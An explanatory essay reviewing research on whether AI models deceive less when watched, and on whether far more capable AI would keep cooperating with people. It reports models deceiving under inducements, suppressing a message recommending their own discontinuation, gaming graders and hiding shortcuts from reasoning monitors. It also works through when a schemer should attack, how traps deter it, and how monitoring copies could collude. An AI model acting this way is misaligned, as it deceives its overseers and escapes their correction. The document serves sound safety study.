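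In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play a stock trader under pressure to perform. It traded on inside information and then hid this from the people it worked for. This showed that a model could deceive its users without being told to, but one trading scenario is a narrow basis for conclusions about deterrence. Two large studies from 2026 varied the conditions across many scenarios.

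### When someone will check the work

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran 628,653 trials with 23 models for the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They measured "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning acts that break a norm or go against what people intended. In one of their 11 settings, a model picks out the workplace messages a chief executive needs to see. One message recommends discontinuing the model, and suppressing that message counts as unsanctioned.

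The researchers varied 12 features of the situation independently. In some trials, the prompt implied that a person would check the work, for example because the user planned to read the emails the model had sent. In others, misbehaving would have achieved nothing, for example because a colleague was reviewing the same material. The researchers also varied whether the prompt described the model's written reasoning as private.

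UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that the prospect of a check had small effects on misbehaviour, and in both directions. If fear of discovery kept these models from misbehaving, that prospect should have reduced misbehaviour almost everywhere. Giving the model an explicit goal, or setting that goal against the aims of the people it worked for, mattered more. Each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, which would turn a rate of 10% into about 14%. When these two features had a clear effect, they increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Checks and futility had clear effects less often, and the direction was much less predictable.

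Järviniemi and colleagues take the weak effect of futility as some evidence that the models were not misbehaving mainly to bring about the consequences. But some models may have missed the futility, because the researchers conveyed it subtly, whereas the goal conflicts often filled several paragraphs.

Much of the misbehaviour was also mild. In one setting, a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase, and Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending it. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned but accepted that it may have been well meant. A model has no reason to hide an act it doesn't treat as wrong, so a check shouldn't change its behaviour. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about acts that a model would treat as wrong.

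*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the team, argues that if a model blackmails its operators in an experiment, its safety training has failed, but the model may have been playing a role rather than reasoning about its own interests.

Overall, more capable models were not clearly more sensitive to strategic features. But the most sensitive quarter of models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and developers have since released stronger models.

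### Deception when checks are weak

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, files and tools, but only one contains an inducement to deceive, of which there are four kinds.

- Pressure threatens a bad outcome, such as replacement if the agent misses a deadline.
- Incentive offers a reward or a competitive advantage.
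- Opportunity draws on weak checking.
- Conflict sets truthful reporting against another demand.

An agent counts as deceptive if it has seen the relevant facts and then misrepresents them in a way that could mislead the recipient. For example, an agent would be deceptive if it received an error message and then reported a successful download. The table gives averages for the nine models.

| Kind of task | Neutral version | With an inducement |
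|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Coding | 10% | 37% |
| Long projects with changing facts | 31% | 87% |

These figures combine all four inducements. In the tool tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, so weak checking was rarely the strongest inducement. Pressure produced the least in every model except the two from DeepSeek. But pressure usually meant a penalty for failing at the task, not for lying about it, so this result doesn't show whether penalties deter lies.

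The opportunity tasks don't isolate the risk of detection either. In one example, an agent must download an aircraft inspection record, and the download fails. In both versions of the task, the agent learns that the recipient can't inspect its files, so the chance of being caught is the same. The neutral version then includes a request for the status of the evidence, while the other adds, "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." This sentence draws attention to the lack of checking, but it also comes close to ordering the agent to report a file that doesn't exist, so an agent that complies may be following instructions rather than exploiting a chance to deceive.

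Xu and colleagues suggest that agents deceive less where others can easily verify the outcome. When offered an inducement, agents deceived in 37% of software engineering tasks, where tests can expose a false report, and in 74% of tasks in medicine and the life sciences. But the two fields differ in many other ways, and some models don't fit the pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 68% of coding tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 64%, while each deceived in 36% of tool tasks.

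Claude Opus 5 deceived less often when Xu and colleagues combined several inducements to deceive. It deceived in 58.7% of tasks when it had only an incentive. Once they had added pressure, conflict and opportunity, it deceived in 19.3% and explicitly refused in 57%. A calculating deceiver should instead find a task more tempting when it offers both a reward and little chance of discovery. Many of Opus 5's responses contained safety warnings, so the combined inducements may have made the request look like an attempt at manipulation. If so, Opus 5 was responding more to how the request looked than to the risk of being caught. The experiment covered one model and one order of adding the inducements.

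### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) attributes the term to Needham and colleagues (2025) and cites evidence that this awareness increases with model size. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's outputs so often stated that it was in a test.

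A test is still informative if the model knows it is being tested but behaves as it would anywhere else. The danger is that the model behaves well only in the test, like the investing agent that recognised the simulation.

Järviniemi and colleagues searched transcripts for signs that models suspected a test. Averaging their published counts over the 11 settings gives rates of 6% for Claude Opus 4, 10% for Opus 4.1 and 23% for Opus 4.5. These figures include only suspicions the models stated.

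The prospect of a check had about as much effect as a goal conflict on how strongly the Claude 4.5 models suspected they were being tested. Announcing a check may therefore change both how likely a model thinks it is to be caught and how likely it thinks the situation is artificial. If its behaviour then changes, it is hard to know which belief was responsible.

*Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, provides more direct evidence that models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that it was part of a test of the model's behaviour, models mentioned testing more often and their bias fell greatly. This doesn't show that the models were honest only under observation, because the added sentence may also have reminded them to be careful, and a biased answer need not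 be a lie.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026), a May 2026 experiment, found less than its title suggests. Copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious, in groups of four. Some prompts told them that university researchers were observing and evaluating them, and others that nobody was. Between the first and last rounds, the variety of the copies' vocabulary rose by 24.9% in the observed debates and 20.6% in the unobserved ones, a difference that was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

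Vocabulary did differ significantly between the observed debates and debates before an academic audience that was not evaluating the copies. The copies with an audience also wrote slightly longer messages. Emotional tone did not differ significantly between any conditions, and the copies drew on the same philosophical positions in all of them. They had no private facts to misreport and nothing to gain by lying. The experiment therefore measured changes in style, which could occur without any change in honesty.

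Researchers still disagree about how much evaluation awareness matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two reports, *Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety* and *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*. Both could be right about different models and tasks.

### How penalties can teach concealment

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader penalises only the misconduct it detects, training can reinforce undetected misconduct.

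Suppose a model can solve a programming problem properly or take a shortcut that the grader accepts as a proper solution. The shortcut scores 1 point more on average because it succeeds more often. A second grader reads the model's written reasoning and deducts 2 points whenever the model mentions the shortcut. The shortcut now scores 1 point less than honest work if the model mentions it, but still scores 1 point more if it doesn't. Training will therefore favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it, even if the model never plans to hide anything. Catching open cheats helped hidden ones spread in a similar way in the evolutionary simulations.

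Someone who monitored only the reasoning would see mentions of the shortcut disappear and might conclude that the model had become more honest, just as someone might misread the drop in complaints about the coffee merchant. In this example, the model can avoid the deduction by doing honest work or by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, but it keeps the extra point only if it takes the shortcut without mentioning it. Penalties can still work when they are tied to the misconduct itself.

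### Learning to please the grader

A model that tries to please its grader is hard to distinguish from one that tries to do what its developers intend, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart. They used checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

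The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose in a coding task between keeping an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
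|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The two copies of a checkpoint differed only in what the documents had taught them, so the gap between them measures how much those beliefs affected their conduct. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Training that rewarded honesty led the model to break fewer promises, but it also made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted. A developer who looked only at the last column would conclude that the model had become more honest and would miss this dependence.

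These percentages come from a single task, and they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the later checkpoint had no safety training. The broader trend has more support. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly chose the coding style they believed the grader preferred, though the size of the increase varied.

The researchers had good reason to change the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models may treat a stated preference as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 did that and submitted the code users would prefer rather than the code the grader supposedly wanted. Anyone who took its answer at face value would have concluded that it was not trying to please a grader.

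Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches a model after its release as a "grader". A model that has learned to satisfy graders may behave well under such a monitor, but its training doesn't settle how it will behave without one. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. That would make sense if the model had partly learned what graders reward, rather than a general aversion to scheming.

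### Telling calculation, habit and honesty apart

A language model may behave well under observation for at least three reasons. It may calculate that lying is too risky. It may have learned to behave well in response to certain cues, such as the word "evaluation", without estimating any risk. Or it may be honest whether or not anyone is watching.

Some models clearly consider what observers will think. Højmark and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model with unauthorised access to the correct answers reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This passage shows that a model can reason about detection, but not that such reasoning explains why it is ordinarily honest.

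To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to vary the risk and the cues independently. To change only the risk, the café owner could weigh every bag on a hidden scale and make sure the merchant hears about it from another supplier. To change only the cues, she could later stop weighing the bags and put a scale he knows is broken on the counter.

| Situation | Merchant who calculates | Merchant who responds to cues | Merchant who is honest regardless |
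|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden scale that he knows works | Fills the bags | Shorts some bags | Fills the bags |
| Visible scale that he knows is broken | Shorts some bags | Fills the bags | Fills the bags |

For language models, the method of Højmark and colleagues could replace the hidden scale. Researchers could train copies of a model on documents implying that reviewers read 1%, 5%, 20% or 90% of the model's reports, and then leave reviewers out of the prompt. Separately, they could vary how much each task looks like a test. They would first confirm that the model knows the truth, as in KnownLieBench, and the task would have to give the model something to gain by lying.

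A model that weighs the gain from lying against the risk of being caught should change its behaviour at a predictable threshold. If a lie gains it 1 point and being caught loses it 18, it should lie when the chance of being caught is below one in eighteen, or about 5.6%. Doubling the gain should double that threshold. A model that responds only to signs of a test should change its behaviour when the task looks more like one, but not when these numbers change. An honest model should tell the truth in all of these cases.

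The experiments so far show signs of both calculation and habit. The later o3 checkpoint changed its behavior because of a belief about its grader, without a reminder in the prompt, which looks more like calculation. Opus 5's refusals as the temptations accumulated look more like a response to cues. GPT-5.5's refusal to lie to customers, even when instructed to, fits all three explanations, because nobody varied the risk of detection or disguised the test. The same model may calculate in one kind of task and follow habit in another.

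Honesty that doesn't depend on observation would be the hardest to establish. A model that stayed honest at every level of risk might have disbelieved the documents or realized it was in an experiment. Researchers could partly guard against this by checking whether the same documents changed other decisions, such as how carefully the model prepared its work for review. They would also need to raise the stakes, because a model that won't lie for a small gain might lie for a larger one.

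## Would AI systems far more capable than people have reason to keep cooperating with them?

Researchers can test today's models, retrain the ones that lie and stop using any they distrust. A system far more capable than its developers might find ways to prevent this, and it would then need other reasons to deal fairly with people.

### The hopeful trend

The economist Scott Sumner thinks that AI systems may have reason to keep cooperating with people because of their intelligence. He argued this at the 2025 LessOnline conference, first in a conversation with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and then in a podcast debate, Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). He thinks agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and he is cautiously optimistic that this will continue beyond human intelligence.

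Cooperation has been expanding for a long time. Single cells came together to form bodies, and people who once dealt mostly with neighbours now trade with strangers on other continents. Cooperation usually produces more than fighting does, and agents who look far ahead should be best placed to see this. They may also reason better about morality. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* sets out this line of thought and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg is a striking exception.

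Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, replied in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025) that the argument combines two claims. The first is that cooperative agents with ethics at least as advanced as ours will dominate the world, which he considers more than 90% likely. The second is that these agents will cooperate with people too, and he is only weakly reassured about that.

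McCluskey's test case is how people treat chickens. Most people know the ethical objections to factory farming, but they seem to respond mainly to cost. His impression is that greater intelligence has not improved how people treat animals, while greater wealth has improved it slightly. He also points out that we judge moral progress by our present standards, so a passing fashion would look like progress too.

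Sumner's wider position implies that psychopaths cannot empathise because their cognition lacks something. In *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025), McCluskey answers that they can empathise but usually don't unless it serves their goals. His evidence is thin, since it comes from an AI search tool's summary of expert opinion, but the distinction between ability and disposition also applies to AI systems far more capable than people.

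The evidence from people and animals is also a poor guide here because an AI system might have less in common with us than even chickens do. The intelligent players who cooperated so well in repeated games were dealing with people much like themselves, who could hurt them by defecting. A comment under McCluskey's post notes that people and animals evolved in the same way and that people recognise this kinship, which affects how they feel about animals. An AI system produced by training would not share that evolutionary history.

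### Four conditions for self-interested cooperation

The merchant deals honestly with the café owner because he expects to do more business with her, she might catch him cheating, she can buy from someone else, and she has money he wants. Each of these conditions seems less likely to hold between people and a much more capable AI system.

A computer system doesn't age, so it could expect to deal with people for a very long time. At δ = 0.99, the merchant would stay honest even if the café owner caught only 0.5% of his light bags. But a system able to overpower people could also decide when the relationship ends. The merchant and the café owner both knew when her lease ran out, but here only the system would know which round was the last.

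Deception would probably get harder to detect as the gap in ability between AI systems and people grew. Developers build capable systems because they are useful for research and business, so using the same ability to deceive people might take almost no extra effort. But the cooperators in Heller and Mohlin's model are safe only if deception takes substantial effort.

Detection also achieves little if nobody can act on it. Suppose the café owner catches half the light bags but depends so heavily on this merchant that she drops him only one in ten times she catches him. Cheating then ends the relationship 5% of the time, just below the 5.6% needed to keep him honest at δ = 0.9. A country that ran its hospitals and power grid on a single AI system would be in much the same position as the café owner.

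Many copies of one AI system may share a reputation, which could give them a reason to keep cooperating. If 1,000 copies each cheat once and people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching each, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one. They could then stop using all the copies, so each copy that cheats for a small gain would put the income of all the others at risk. But this calculation assumes that catching one copy is independent of catching another. If one copy finds a way to avoid detection, the others can probably use it too.

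People can also inspect a program's workings or run it in a simulation, as Alice did with her investment assistant. But a far more capable system might recognise that it was in a simulation, and might predict its users better than they could predict it.

### Behaving well until it no longer pays

A long horizon makes a selfish agent more patient, but patience can also help it wait for a better chance to defect. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls an AI system a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. He argues that if good performance is a useful route to power, a system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to perform well, while the goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. Training could therefore produce a schemer even if nobody intended it.

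Suppose continued cooperation is worth 20 to such a system, a successful takeover 100 and a failed attempt nothing. It should cooperate as long as its chance of success is below 20%. If its abilities grow until the chance is 30%, it should attack, even though its goals have not changed. People would get no warning from its earlier conduct, just as the café owner could not tell from 900 full bags whether the merchant was selfish.

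Carlsmith's personal estimate was that a goal-directed system somewhat more capable than people would have about a 25% chance of scheming if developers trained it with the standard methods of the time and it understood its own situation. This is not the probability of a takeover, since a schemer might never get a good opportunity.

Scheming may not work well. Training might keep changing a system's goals even if it behaves well, so any power it gained might serve a different goal. Schemers must also do extra reasoning about when to defect, which could lower their scores in training. Developers could add to this burden by putting systems under time pressure and making traps hard to distinguish from real chances to escape. In the example above, if half the apparent opportunities were traps, a 30% chance of success would fall to 15%, and the system should keep cooperating.

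Carlsmith thinks the risk that AI systems will stop cooperating with people rises with capability, because a more powerful system is better able to escape and to coordinate with others. Traps would not deter a system that could always recognise them.

### Replacing one fight with many trades

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing what such a system has to lose. They argue that under current law, an AI company would want to shut down or reprogram a system whose goals differ from the company's, and the system would want to prevent this. Each side has reason to disable the other permanently, because a weakened opponent could strike back. They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma.

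| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The threat of punishment adds nothing here, because the system already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little, but it would only transfer value from people to the system, and people would be tempted to withdraw it. In some versions of the game, no transfer is large enough. If attacking a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the system from attacking. That leaves them 2,999, which is less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the system alone.

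Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

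This calculation favors trade too much because it assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. A more realistic attacker would keep its earlier profits and compare 5,000 with the value of the trades still to come. To prefer trade, it would have to expect at least 1,667 further rounds at every moment, which requires a continuation probability of 99.94%. At a continuation probability of 99.9%, all future trade is worth only 3,000, and no number of rounds makes up the difference, though Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades required.

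Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side will trade only if it is confident enough that the other will too, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium. The payoffs determine how confident each side must be.

| Trades expected | Value to each side | Required confidence that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

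For this reason, Salib and Goldstein favour granting the rights early, while people could still exploit the systems instead. Giving up that advantage would be a believable sign that people meant to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern groups that still need each other, and neither group was becoming vastly more capable than the other.

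### When people have little left to offer

People could still have something to sell to an AI system that did every job better than they did. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour but charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines and save its computing for more valuable work.

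Whether such systems would have reason to keep cooperating with people depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were scarce, a system that could do the same work with less energy than people would save energy by replacing its human workers, and it would have a reason to take over the power supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in that case.

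Comparative advantage shows that trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side would expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both would do better with an equal split. If the AI system instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 5% of resources, it would expect about 90% from fighting, and people could keep no more than a tenth by agreement. People's share would approach zero as the AI system's victory became more certain and less destructive.

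Salib and Goldstein compare people to cleaner fish, which can swim safely into the mouths of predators because the predators can't clean their own teeth. An AI system that could build robots for every task would have less need to be so careful with people.

The rights might also speed up the change. A system that is not yet strong enough to win could trade peacefully, use its wealth to become stronger and attack once people could no longer stop it. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AI systems full privacy rights and the right to copy themselves freely. They also suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack, to make victory less valuable. These measures require people to detect violations and enforce the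 rules, which becomes harder as the gap in ability grows.

### Making promises to AI systems

Other proposals would reward a system for revealing that its goals conflict with ours. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on systems too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Such systems might accept a modest reward for admitting their aims and helping people guard against stronger successors.

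The main difficulty is that a system may not believe the promise. Suppose it has a 5% chance of seizing everything and thinks there is only a 25% chance that people will keep their word. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people must promise it more than 20% of everything to make honesty the better choice. If its chance of success were 50%, they would have to promise it more than 200%, which is impossible. Even a system that trusted people completely would want more than half if it had a 50% chance of success.

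Systems that gain little from extra resources would be easier to satisfy. If the value a system places on resources grows with their square root, a guaranteed 0.25% of all resources is worth as much to it as a 5% chance of getting all of them. A commenter on the Redwood proposal considers the case for offering deals to such systems extremely strong, because satisfying them would take so small a share of future resources.

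AI systems have good reason to be suspicious of people. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to them in tests and control much of what they see and believe. Højmark and colleagues, for example, trained copies of o3 on invented documents. Such training is useful for measuring honesty, but it also gives later models a reason to doubt what people tell them. Lukas Finnveden has proposed that companies adopt a policy stating when they intend to be honest with AI systems. The policy would help only if the systems believed the company had adopted it.

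Another approach is to rely less on promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete soon and verify, so that a system wouldn't have to trust people for decades. But such a deal can secure only help that is useful now, and it can't bind a system that later becomes strong enough to do without further payment.

Some people object to any bargaining with AI systems. One critic, commenting on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, thinks people are very unlikely to outwit systems known to be excellent manipulators. The objection is strongest for complicated, long-term agreements, because they give a clever party the most opportunity to shape the terms.

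### When AI systems cooperate with one another

McCluskey's first claim could come true in a way that makes people worse off. Suppose two coffee merchants let AI systems set their prices. A bag costs each merchant $10, and 100 cafés each buy one bag a day from whichever merchant charges less. If the prices match, half the cafés buy from each merchant.

| Prices | Daily profit |
|---|---|
| Both charge $14 | $200 each |
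| One charges $13, the other $14 | $300 for the cheaper, nothing for the other |
| Both charge $11 | $50 each |

If each system responds to a price cut by charging $11 from then on, a system that undercuts the other gains $100 once and loses $150 on every later day. The high price can therefore be an equilibrium if the chance of another day's trade is at least 40%. The systems don't have to exchange messages, because each can see the other's price. Every condition that helped the merchant and the café owner cooperate is present, but the cafés pay $300 a day more than they would at $11.

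Greater foresight can make algorithmic price-fixing easier to sustain. A test that scored only cooperation between sellers would count such price-fixing as a success, along with the cartels that Claude Fable 5 formed in Andon Labs' simulations.

Collusion between AI systems that are supposed to monitor one another also lowers p, even if the monitor is able to detect misconduct. Carlsmith discusses coordination between AI systems with different goals as one way scheming might benefit them. Salib and Goldstein add that copies with identical goals are best treated as a single agent if they can coordinate. Ten copies checking one another's work may then provide no more protection than one copy checking its own.

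### Cooperating from interest and from values

A selfish system cooperates with people only while doing so serves its interests better than the alternatives. More capacity might help it see the value of trade, which could be enough to make a moderately capable system cooperate. But as its lead over people grows, it has less to fear from detection and punishment, needs less of what they offer, and has a better chance of taking what it still needs. Past some point, it has reason to cooperate only with agents that can still help or harm it.

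A system that cares about people's welfare doesn't need these conditions to keep cooperating. Greater capacity makes its cooperation more useful without making betrayal more attractive. Similarly, a merchant who cares enough about the café owner's welfare will fill her bags even if she has no scale to weigh them, and more skill only makes him better at supplying her.

The values would have to include concern for people, however. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Reciprocators, for example, care only about their own kind. AI systems like these could be generous to each other and still give people nothing if they concluded that people were a different kind of agent.

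Greater intelligence might also correct bad values. Sumner suggests that an AI system built by Nazis would treat Jews better if it were *not* aligned with its makers' values. In his second post, McCluskey partly agrees, but thinks this probably depends on whether the makers' values contradict one another. Better reasoning can expose contradictions, but a consistent indifference to people doesn't contain any.

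A developer who relies on an AI system's self-interest has to keep people useful to the system and able to punish it, while one who relies on its values has to instil the right ones and check whether the training worked. The developer can't tell that from good behaviour alone, as the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in the last round showed.
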